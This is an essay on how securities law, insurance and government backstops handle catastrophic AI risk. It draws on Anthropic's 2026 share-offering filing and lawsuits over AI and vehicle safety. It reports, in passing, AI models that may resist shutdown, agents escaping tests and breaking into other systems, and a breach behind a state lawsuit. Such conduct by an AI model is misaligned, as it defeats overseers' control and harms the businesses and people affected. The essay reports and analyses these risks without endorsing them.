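Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading in November. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages (about 28%), according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which also develops AI and went public in June, spent 38 of more than 250 pages (about 15%) on risks, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Page counts are a poor measure of how much an investor learns, though, since risk sections are repetitive and lawyers write them partly as a defence against future lawsuits.

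Anthropic warns that its models could resist being shut down, break into other companies' systems or help people build weapons. It also says the liability limits in its contracts may not be enforceable or adequate when an agent causes harm, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Anthropic says the entire insurance industry might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover the damage from a catastrophe. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* adds that the company might be unable to buy some AI insurance at all.

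The newsletter thezvi, in a close reading of the filing, argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. This is partly because risk factors concern what could happen to the shares, so harm to the public mostly appears as a source of lawsuits, lost customers and regulation.

The filing is much more precise about what Anthropic owes its suppliers. At the end of September, the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal. About $69.8 billion of this is due within a year. Paying it would leave $62 billion of the September money, before counting new revenue or what the company raised in November. The total excludes at least another $145 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on chips from Google and AMD under deals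 without fixed dollar amounts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

These commitments matter to the public as well as to investors, because suppliers could compete with injured people for a failed company's money. Suppose an AI company goes bankrupt with $200 billion for its unsecured creditors. It owes injured people $100 billion, and suppliers claim $300 billion for cancelled contracts. Everyone would get half of what they are owed, although the injured people would have been paid in full if the suppliers had no claims. The real effect would probably be smaller, since suppliers normally have to resell what they can and reduce their claims.

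SpaceX is one of those suppliers, with commitments from Anthropic worth up to $120.5 billion. Its shareholders could therefore lose money from an accident at Anthropic, even if SpaceX's own models were safe.

Shareholders who dislike Anthropic's approach to risk do not have the votes to change it. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic itself warns that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). Founder control could help the public, because founders can pay for oversight that shareholders would rather skip, but it also lets founders ignore investors who want more oversight.

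### The numbers investors would need

To estimate their share of a catastrophe, investors would need at least the following:

- the limits of the developer's insurance, and what the policies exclude;
- its promises to cover the losses of customers and verifiers;
- the cost of past incidents, including staff time and delayed releases;
- how often its tests have missed dangerous behaviour;
- what would be left for shareholders after, say, a $10 billion or a $100 billion judgment.

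Press coverage of the Anthropic and SpaceX filings reports none of these figures, and the rules do not generally require companies to disclose them. Accounting rules require companies to describe some of the indemnities they have given, but a company may say that it cannot estimate the maximum cost. Other developers have disclosed little more. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance cover for new AI risks, but that figure came from unnamed sources.

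Indemnities are especially easy to overlook. If Anthropic had promised to cover the losses of Irregular, the verifier, Anthropic's shareholders would pay for a break-in during testing even if a court held Irregular liable.

Companies have reasons to keep some of this private. If a company publishes its insurance limit, people who sue it know how much to ask for, and details of failed tests might help criminals. A developer could avoid most of these problems by publishing totals and broad ranges.

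### Three claims after a safety failure

Suppose a developer's agents have escaped from tests several times, and the developer sells shares without mentioning the escapes. A later escape disables thousands of businesses, and the share price collapses. Shareholders could consider three claims.

| Claim | What they must prove | Who may have to pay | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 | An important false statement or omission in the registration statement | The company, its directors, underwriters and named experts | People who bought shares from the offering |
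| Rule 10b-5 | Deliberate or reckless deception that caused their loss | The company and the people who made the statements | People who traded at the distorted price |
| Caremark | Directors' bad faith in overseeing a central risk | The directors, or their insurers | The company |

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is the easiest provision for investors to sue under, because they do not have to show that anyone meant to deceive them and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. For example, in March 2026 a court dismissed fraud claims against C3.ai, an AI software company, but kept a narrow claim about the documents for its share offering, according to Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026).

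Damages under Section 11 are roughly the offering price minus what the shares are worth later. If someone pays $100 and sells at $40, the loss is $60. The company can reduce this by proving that something else caused part of the fall, such as a $20 drop across the whole market.

Underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, are also liable unless they investigated reasonably. An underwriter's liability normally cannot exceed the total price of the shares it sold. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering, and IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports 22 underwriters. One that sold a tenth of the shares could owe up to about $8.1 billion. That is 81 times the assets of the hypothetical verifier, so underwriters have a strong reason to investigate carefully. But they only need to check that the filing is accurate. If a developer honestly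 describes a 2% risk, its underwriters can sell the shares without asking it to reduce the risk.

A verifier could also be liable under Section 11 if it let a developer name it in the registration statement as the expert behind a safety assessment. It would be liable only for that assessment, and could defend itself by showing that it had investigated properly. Directors and underwriters would have less duty to check the assessment because an expert had certified it. Most AI evaluators would presumably refuse to be named, since their fees are tiny compared with the value of a share offering. Investors would then have to judge the developer's safety claims without an expert's certification.

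Two limits make Section 11 much less useful to investors after a catastrophe. Investors must sue within three years of the offering, even if a danger stays hidden for longer. They must also trace their shares to the registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Anthropic let employees sell some of their existing shares from the first day of trading. Once those shares mixed with the new ones, later buyers could find it very hard to prove which kind they had bought.

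### When silence becomes fraud

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 covers statements made at any time, including in press releases and interviews. Investors who sue under it must show that a statement was false or misleading, that the speaker knew this or was reckless, and that the deception caused their loss. Many claims fail early because investors must set out specific facts before they can demand the company's internal documents. Coffee objects that when investors win damages, the company's current shareholders largely pay for them.

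Staying silent is usually not fraud. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate Rule 10b-5, even if the company had a duty to disclose the information. Investors could not sue the developer in the example under that rule merely for keeping quiet about earlier escapes, but they could if it had said its test networks were sealed when its managers knew they were not.

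A warning can also mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court let the investors' claim go ahead in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

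A case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, resembles a hidden AI incident even more closely. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data on its Google+ social network. Google kept the flaw secret, while Alphabet told investors in its quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. An appeals court revived the investors' lawsuit in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

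Investors would find it harder to sue Anthropic on this theory over its three break-ins, because it published an account of them about three months before its S-1. Google said nothing about Gemini's break-ins until the press reported them, but investors would struggle to show that incidents with no known damage mattered to such a large company.

### How a safety failure becomes a board failure

In a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 Delaware case, shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. They must show that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks, or knowingly ignored the warnings of the system they had. Carelessness is not enough, and most of these claims fail.

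In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder lawsuit over ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries to proceed. Listeria, a dangerous bacterium, had contaminated the company's products, and three people died. The company recalled everything it had made, laid off over a third of its staff and ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment on terms that hurt existing shareholders.

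Blue Bell's managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for considering it and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad news. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Blue Bell's government inspections did not persuade the court, because they did not show that the directors themselves were monitoring anything. The case later settled for $60 million.

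Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way of hearing about safety complaints, and that it treated the first crash largely as a public-relations problem. A Delaware judge let the case continue in 2021, and the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle it. None of that money went to the victims' families, whom Boeing compensated separately.

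At Boeing, the same failure also led to a claim that the company had deceived investors. In 2022 Boeing paid the SEC a $200 million penalty over statements it made to investors after the 737 MAX crashes, including an assurance that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. The SEC alleged that Boeing already knew the plane's software posed a safety problem. Boeing did not admit or deny this.

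An AI developer's directors would presumably have to treat control of its models as mission critical. In a Caremark case over a breach like the one at Hugging Face, lawyers would ask whether anyone was required to report the early warnings to the board. If the directors had received the warnings, discussed them and made a bad decision in good faith, the claim would probably fail.

The claim may also fail if the developer broke no law. In 2020 hackers used software from SolarWinds to get into the networks of government agencies and large companies. SolarWinds shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, alleging that a board committee had gone more than two years without reporting to the board on cybersecurity. The court dismissed the case in 2022. It criticised the oversight but found no bad faith, and noted that the directors had not let the company break the law. Blue Bell and Boeing, by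 contrast, worked under detailed safety regulations. Laws such as SB 53 carry only small fines, but they could matter far more to directors, because a board that knowingly let a developer break its own safety framework would be letting it break the law.

A company's state of incorporation also affects who can sue its directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people its business affects. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, not people injured by a model. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas has since allowed listed companies to set a minimum stake, of up to 3%, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. At the value of SpaceX's offering, a 3% stake would be worth about $53 billion.

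### What AI investors have sued over

Several organisations count AI-related securities class actions. Legal 500 gives figures from Cornerstone Research and NERA, two economic consultancies, and from the D&O Diary. CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes suits about the demand for AI products, so its totals for 2023 to 2025 are higher.

| Source | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
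|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornerstone Research | 7 | 15 | 16 | 15 by the end of June |
| NERA | – | – | 17 | 18 by the end of June |
| D&O Diary | – | – | 16 | 24 by the end of September |
| CRA | 9 | 23 | 21 | 7 by the end of March |

In the first half of 2026, AI suits made up 13% of the main group of filings that Cornerstone tracks but nearly three-quarters of investors' alleged losses, according to InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026). These losses are falls in market value, not court awards.

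CRA examined 87 suits filed between 2021 and March 2026, many of which made several kinds of allegation. In 67, investors alleged that a company had misled them about demand for its AI products or the money it could make from AI, and in 37 that it had exaggerated what its AI could do. CRA has no separate category for safety. *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (Shah, Riper and Nasta, 2026) found that only six of 51 suits concerned a failure of the AI itself, including one about a model that mispriced loans.

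Still, a few investors have sued over physical safety, mostly in cases involving vehicles. TuSimple, which developed self-driving trucks, settled for $189 million, the largest settlement that Shah and colleagues report. Investors sued in 2022, after The Wall Street Journal reported that one of TuSimple's trucks had swerved across an Arizona motorway and hit a barrier. They accused the company of rushing its tests and hiding safety problems. They later added claims about its dealings with a related Chinese business, so the settlement amount reflects more than the safety failure.

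General Motors' investors sued after a robotaxi run by its subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. The court dismissed some claims because they concerned vague boasts, but allowed one that Cruise had misrepresented how much human oversight its "driverless" cars needed. Tesla's investors sued in August 2025, accusing it of hiding the risk that its self-driving cars were dangerous. Reuters' *Tesla, Musk Sued by Shareholders Over Robotaxi Claims* (2025) reports that in Tesla's first public test, robotaxis sped, entered the wrong lane and let passengers out in the middle of busy roads. Tesla's shares fell 6.1% in two days.

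Investors sued Evolv, which makes AI weapons scanners for places such as schools, partly over an outside verifier's test report. They alleged that the public version of the report differed from the one Evolv had received privately, and that Evolv had not disclosed its part in shaping the public version. They also accused the company of exaggerating how well its scanners worked and of improper accounting. In April 2026 the parties asked a court to approve a $15 million settlement.

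Large payments are the exception. Shah and colleagues found eight AI-related settlements by January 2026, with a median of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions in general. They also cite an analysis of the first nine rulings on requests to dismiss AI suits. In all nine, the judge threw out at least part of the case. Judges want a specific false statement, which gives companies a reason to make vague promises about safety, although SB 53's requirement to publish a framework should give investors more specific claims to test.

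There are no reports of investors suing over the AI agent incidents of 2026. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, and Anthropic had none until November. Google's and Meta's models did too little known damage to move the companies' share prices much. Securities suits usually follow a sharp fall in share price, so a company can have many near misses without being sued.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, accusing it of developing a dangerous product without adequate safety procedures and of misleading consumers about its testing. Bonta calls the breach one of 80 known incidents in Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI had confidentially filed for a share offering in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, but Altman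 has signalled that it will wait. If OpenAI goes ahead, it will have to tell investors about California's lawsuit, and they will be able to sue under Section 11 if it leaves out anything important about the incidents behind the lawsuit.

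## Insurance, share prices and the public backstop

A company can warn investors about a catastrophe without estimating its cost, but an insurer that covers one has to set a premium. If insurers, shareholders or lenders charged careless developers more than careful ones, outsiders would learn something about the risk and developers would have a reason to reduce it.

### How insurers set a premium

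A premium starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its likely size. The insurer adds its running costs, its profit, a margin in case its estimates are wrong, and the cost of capital, which is the return its investors want on the money it keeps ready for bad years.

Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance a year of an AI accident that uses up the whole policy. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the accidents are independent, $200 million is enough to pay every claim in more than 99.8% of years. But if all the businesses use the same model, and accidents happen only when that model fails for all of them at once, the insurer gets no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other.

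| | Independent accidents | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims in a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money needed for a bad year | $200 million | $10 billion |
| Part supplied by the insurer's investors | $100 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital, at 8% | $8 million | $792 million |
| Premium per customer, before running costs and profit | $108,000 | $892,000 |

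The average loss is the same, but the premium is more than eight times as high. Few customers would pay almost 9% of a policy's limit each year to insure against a 1% risk.

Many businesses rely on the same few AI models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have over 80% of the market in which companies pay to build on a large model. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb one very large AI loss but cannot readily price a model provider's mistake that hits many customers at once. A faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike hit many customers at once in July 2024, disabling about 8.5 million Windows computers. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, an online memo, cites an estimate that insured losses from the outage could reach $1.5 billion.

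Insurers also have few past AI claims to estimate the chance of a loss from. Trout and colleagues propose using tests instead. Repeated trials under normal conditions would show how often a system fails, and deliberate attacks would show how bad a failure could be. The insurer would then adjust the premium for how much the customer uses AI, what the system is allowed to do, the customer's industry and the risk of many claims at once. This would give insurers a reason to pay for good verification. But the method depends on the tests finding the important failures, and nobody knows whether they do for catastrophic risks.

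### Exclusions and specialist policies

Most insurers that cover AI never decided to do so. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from older policies that do not mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage and have begun to remove it.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such filings.

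If a restaurant's AI ordering agent gives a customer wrong allergen information and she ends up in hospital, the restaurant's insurer may refuse to pay if the policy excludes AI-related harm. She can still sue the restaurant, but a small restaurant may not have the money. Exclusions therefore leave more deployers unable to pay damages, and may lead victims to pursue the developer instead.

A few insurers now sell policies written for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions, and finds that insurers are specialising. In their public materials, Munich Re emphasises models whose performance declines over time, Armilla emphasises false answers, and Coalition emphasises deepfake fraud. The survey relied largely on insurers' public statements, so the contracts may cover less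 than it suggests.

The specialist policies cover up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest business users will need ten to a hundred times as much, and think insurers could provide it by 2030 if they cooperate. Their forecast may be optimistic, because the lead author and several co-authors work for a company that insures AI.

No frontier developer appears to have published its insurance limits. Unnamed sources have said that OpenAI has $300 million of cover, which would pay for less than 0.1% of the damage in the hypothetical $400 billion accident. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers could provide a single company with at most about $20 billion, or 5% of the damage in the hypothetical accident.

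Insurers are starting to price everyday AI losses, but mostly refuse to price catastrophes. They may refuse even when they think a catastrophe is unlikely. An insurer that estimates the chance at 0.1% may still turn down the risk if it cannot rule out that the true figure is 5%, or if one claim could bankrupt it.

### Can insurers make developers safer?

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by charging careless customers more, inspecting them or refusing to cover them until they improve. Trout (2025) examines when the benefits of these efforts outweigh the harm from moral hazard.

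He first asks why AI developers would take too little care without insurance. They are racing for customers, their founders tend to be optimistic, and rivals can copy their safety research without paying for it. He thinks insurance would add little to what the largest technology companies can pay in damages, since they could already cover a $20 billion judgment themselves.

Trout then sets out conditions under which insurers are likely to reduce harm:

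- They specialise in one industry, or the companies they insure own them.
- They cover rare disasters that hurt outsiders, since customers already punish companies for everyday product failures.
- They face little competition, so a rival cannot take a customer that they have spent money making safer.
- The law holds their customers strictly liable. Under negligence, an insurer that dominates the market can save money by keeping the industry's standard of care low.

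The AI market does not meet these conditions, so Trout would create one that does. Only the few most advanced developers would have to buy insurance, for named catastrophes and with limits of at least $2 billion. They could not use a captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few would sell up to several hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the limit a year. He expects no offers above about $500 million, so the developers would have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government would force existing insurers to share the risk.

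Trout's model is the American nuclear industry. Members of the industry's mutual insurer must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took its concerns to the utility's board and regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. Few AI verifiers could do the same, because a developer can usually end their access.

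If the invented developer had a $2 billion policy, halving its 2% risk through the extra oversight would save the insurer an expected $20 million a year. The oversight costs $1 billion, so the insurer could not offer a discount large enough to pay for it. But the insurer would be willing to pay for the verifier's $5 million check, provided the developer had to act on the findings. It could also refuse to insure a developer that skipped the oversight, which would be a much stronger threat than a higher premium if the law required insurance.

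*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a liability rule to go with compulsory insurance. A developer would be strictly liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, but its liability would be limited to a fixed cap. Liability would also be exclusive, meaning that victims could claim only from the developer, so insurers would not have to cover several companies for the same accident.

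Trout argues that a liability cap need not make developers less careful. A company's assets already limit what it can pay, so he reasons that a cap well above those assets, backed by compulsory insurance, would put more money at risk than there is now. He doubts that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful. But if the invented developer had $50 billion in assets and $20 billion of insurance, victims could collect only $70 billion, however high the cap. Exclusive liability would also free verifiers from victims' claims, so a company in Irregular's position would owe nothing to people harmed by a test it had set up badly.

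In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, a summary of their research published by the Institute for Law & AI, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers can manage the most important AI risks. They point to insurance against hacking, where insurers have tried for more than two decades to improve security, with little success.

Companies hid most cyberattacks, so insurers had poor data, and attackers kept changing their methods. After an unexpected wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. They still judged customers largely by questionnaires, because thorough inspections annoyed customers and drove them to competitors. Premiums depended mostly on a company's revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower them. After an attack, insurers also sent in lawyers, who sometimes kept the causes out of written records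 in case of a lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to help developers avoid liability in similar ways without making their systems much safer.

Trout and colleagues view the same market more favourably. In one survey of German businesses, losses from hacking rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy. The difference may be weak evidence of insurers' influence, because companies that take security seriously may be more likely to buy insurance.

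Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to tell one developer's risk from another's, but answers that they can still require particular precautions, and that a premium based on size would at least discourage developers from expanding too fast. This is a partial answer, because insurers can only require precautions they know work. His better reply is that the competition Schwarcz and Wolff describe would disappear if developers had to buy insurance from one specialist. The evidence from hacking is therefore a strong argument against leaving catastrophic AI risk to the ordinary insurance market, but a weaker one against his plan.

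### Share prices after a disaster

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's share price. They measure how the shares usually move with the market, then compare that with how they moved when the news came out.

Suppose a company is worth $50 billion and its shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% the market moves. On the day the company reports an accident, the market falls 1% and the company's shares fall 6%. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 points of this drop. The other 4.8 points, called the abnormal return, are worth $2.4 billion. If the shares often move by 2% for no clear reason, a fall of 4.8% is probably too large to be chance. Akey and Appel used this method to show that parent companies gained from the *Bestfoods* ruling.

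BP is a useful test because we know roughly what its disaster cost. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's New York-listed shares fell by less than 1% the next day, when few people knew that oil was leaking. By 25 June they had dropped from about $60 to $27, which took more than $100 billion off the company's value. The American market fell by about 11% over the same period, which leaves roughly $85 billion of BP's loss that the market's fall doesn't explain.

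In July 2016 BP put the total cost of the spill at $61.6 billion before tax and $44 billion after tax. Shareholders bear the after-tax cost, and when the share price was at its lowest they had lost nearly twice that much. By the end of 2010 the price had recovered to about $44 a share, and the abnormal loss had fallen to about $60 billion. The comparison is rough because BP paid over many years and also lost business, and because an eight-month event study picks up a lot of unrelated news. But it suggests that investors noticed the liability too late, overreacted, and then came closer to the right figure as they learned more.

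Investors also had reason to expect BP to pay, because it could afford to. If the hypothetical developer caused $400 billion of harm, an event study could measure a loss of at most $50 billion, because that is all the developer's shareholders had to lose.

Nobody appears to have published an event study of the AI agent incidents of 2026. The only developers involved that had listed shares at the time, Alphabet and Meta, are so large that a reaction would be hard to detect. If a company is worth $3 trillion, its shares might often move 1.5%, or $45 billion, for no clear reason. News that gave it a 2% chance of losing $50 billion should reduce its value by $1 billion, or about 0.03%, and an event study would not detect so small a change even if investors priced the news perfectly.

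### Anthropic's offering price

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The National reports that the price was above the initial range but below the $92 that Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan thought the shares were worth.

Banks set the first price range before they have all the orders, so a price above it shows only that demand was stronger than they first guessed. Investors may still have worried about liability, because they can fear a catastrophe and still buy if they expect enough growth.

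A simple formula shows why the price cannot separate the two. A company's value is roughly next year's cash for shareholders, divided by the return they want minus the growth they expect plus the yearly chance of losing everything. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two investors expect $60 billion of cash next year and want a 10% return:

| | Expected growth | Yearly chance of losing everything | Value |
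|---|---|---|---|
| First investor | 6% | 0% | 60 ÷ (10% − 6% + 0%) = $1.5 trillion |
| Second investor | 8% | 2% | 60 ÷ (10% − 8% + 2%) = $1.5 trillion |

Both would pay $83 a share, though only the second thinks the company might be destroyed. Growth estimates for a company this new differ by far more than two points. The $9 difference between the offering price and Khan's estimate comes to about $160 billion across the whole company. The risks he mentioned were growth, costs and competition.

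About 80 researchers, executives and academics called Anthropic reckless the day before its shares began trading. An event study cannot measure the effect of their statement, because the shares had no earlier market price for comparison. Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers could learn more from a sudden change in the law. If Congress unexpectedly shielded developers from tort claims, the rise in Anthropic's share price would give some indication of how much liability investors had expected.

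### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond separates the risk of disaster from everything else that affects a share price. Investors lend money, which stays in a trust. If a defined disaster happens, the trust pays it to the company or insurer that issued the bond. If not, investors get it back with interest, known as the coupon. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

Suppose the invented developer issues $100 million of one-year bonds that pay out after a catastrophe. The coupon has three parts:

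| Part of the coupon | Rate | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on safe investments | 4% | $4 million |
| Expected loss, from a 2% chance of losing everything | 2% | $2 million |
| Extra return for taking the risk | 4% | $4 million |
| Total | 10% | $10 million |

The trust earns the first $4 million by investing the money safely, so the developer pays the other $6 million. If the developer buys the extra oversight and investors believe the risk has halved, the coupon falls to 9% and the developer saves $1 million. It would therefore need $100 billion of bonds, the same amount that liability requires, for the saving to cover the $1 billion cost of the oversight. The entire catastrophe bond market was worth only about $60 billion at the end of 2025.

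Small bonds could still be informative. If two developers issued bonds on identical terms and one had to pay a 12% coupon while the other paid 10%, investors would evidently think the first developer more dangerous. The coupon would not prove how large they think the risk is, because investors who accept 10% might think the risk is 2%, or might think it is 3% and want only 3% extra for taking it.

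Trout and colleagues list these bonds among ideas worth exploring, but warn that investors know far less about a model than its developer does. Someone would still have to assess the risk before investors would buy. The bonds would also need a clear trigger. Scientists can measure a hurricane's wind speed within hours, whereas a court may take years to decide whether a model caused a disaster. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because storms rarely affect the stock market. But an AI catastrophe might also reduce the value of their other investments, so they would probably want a higher interest rate.

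### The Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act caps the American nuclear industry's liability and divides the cost of a reactor accident between companies and the public. Compensation for victims comes in layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The plant's private insurers | $500 million |
| Second | All reactor operators together, after the accident | $13 billion |
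| Above the cap | Nobody in advance; Congress decides what to do | No fixed amount |

Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer, but the Price-Anderson Act sets no money aside for large accidents at commercial reactors. It only commits Congress to considering what is needed to compensate the public. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, so no accident has tested the second layer or Congress's commitment.

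The cap is a subsidy, because operators do not pay for insurance against damage above it. Economists disagree widely about the size of the subsidy. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated it at almost $22 million a year per reactor. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected their calculation and got about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office (2008) put it at about $600,000. The estimates differ so much largely because an accident above the cap has never happened in the United States, so economists have to judge how likely one is. Trout and colleagues report that the scheme has made the government a modest profit, but the government has not yet faced a large claim.

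Many European countries belong to the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, under which governments have promised in advance to contribute to compensation. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), at least €700 million comes from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from member states together. The paper warns that a similar scheme for AI could lead to disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

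Trout and colleagues want to explore a version of Price-Anderson, the US nuclear liability law, for AI. Insurers would pay first, then a mutual owned by the developers, and then the government. Kierans and colleagues also consider nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI. The mutual would resemble Friedman's plan to make rivals cover what a failed developer cannot pay. But layers the same size as the nuclear ones would cover only 3.4% of the damage in the $400 billion accident.

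Copying the American cap could also make developers less careful. The hypothetical developer stands to lose $50 billion. If the law capped its liability at the $13.5 billion in the first two layers, insurers and rivals would pay most of that, and its shareholders would lose very little. Trout's 2024 plan avoids this by setting the cap above what the developer could pay.

### Charging for the public's guarantee

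The general objection to a state backstop is moral hazard. If taxpayers will pay for a catastrophe, developers and their insurers have less reason to prevent one. Trout and colleagues acknowledge some evidence of this in the American terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy.

Supporters of a written government guarantee argue that taxpayers already insure AI developers against disaster. A government could not credibly refuse to repair hospitals and power grids after an AI disaster, whatever it had said beforehand. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which grounded airlines and halted building projects until the government intervened. Developers pay nothing for the current unwritten guarantee. A written guarantee would let the government charge them and set safety conditions.

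*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), also by Trout, proposes that the government charge each developer a fee based on its risk and return the money to the industry for safety research. In the invented example, taxpayers would cover the $350 billion that the developer cannot pay. A fair annual fee would be 2% of that, or $7 billion, without the extra oversight, and 1%, or $3.5 billion, with it. The oversight would therefore save the developer $3.5 billion in fees, as well as the $0.5 billion it already saves in expected liability. The total saving of $4 billion equals the full benefit to society and exceeds the oversight's $1 billion cost, so the fee would give the developer a financial reason to pay for the oversight, which liability alone could not.

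The government should use the backstop to pay victims and let the developer go bankrupt. If it also rescued the company, shareholders would no longer have their $50 billion at risk. Even if the government saved all the fees, they would take a century to add up to $350 billion, so taxpayers would still have to provide most of the money after an early accident.

The fee improves safety only if the government can tell careful developers from careless ones. The American fund for oil spills charges a fixed tax on each barrel, whatever precautions the company takes, and Trout expects funds like this to have the worst moral hazard. A fee based only on computing power would have the same problem. Officials would need to know whether the invented developer's risk was 2% or 1% to charge it correctly, and private insurers are unwilling to make that same judgement. The government has some advantages,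 including classified tests of what models can do and the power to demand access. But it is easier to lobby than an insurer with its own money at stake, and the developers with the most to gain from a low fee would be among the largest companies in the country.
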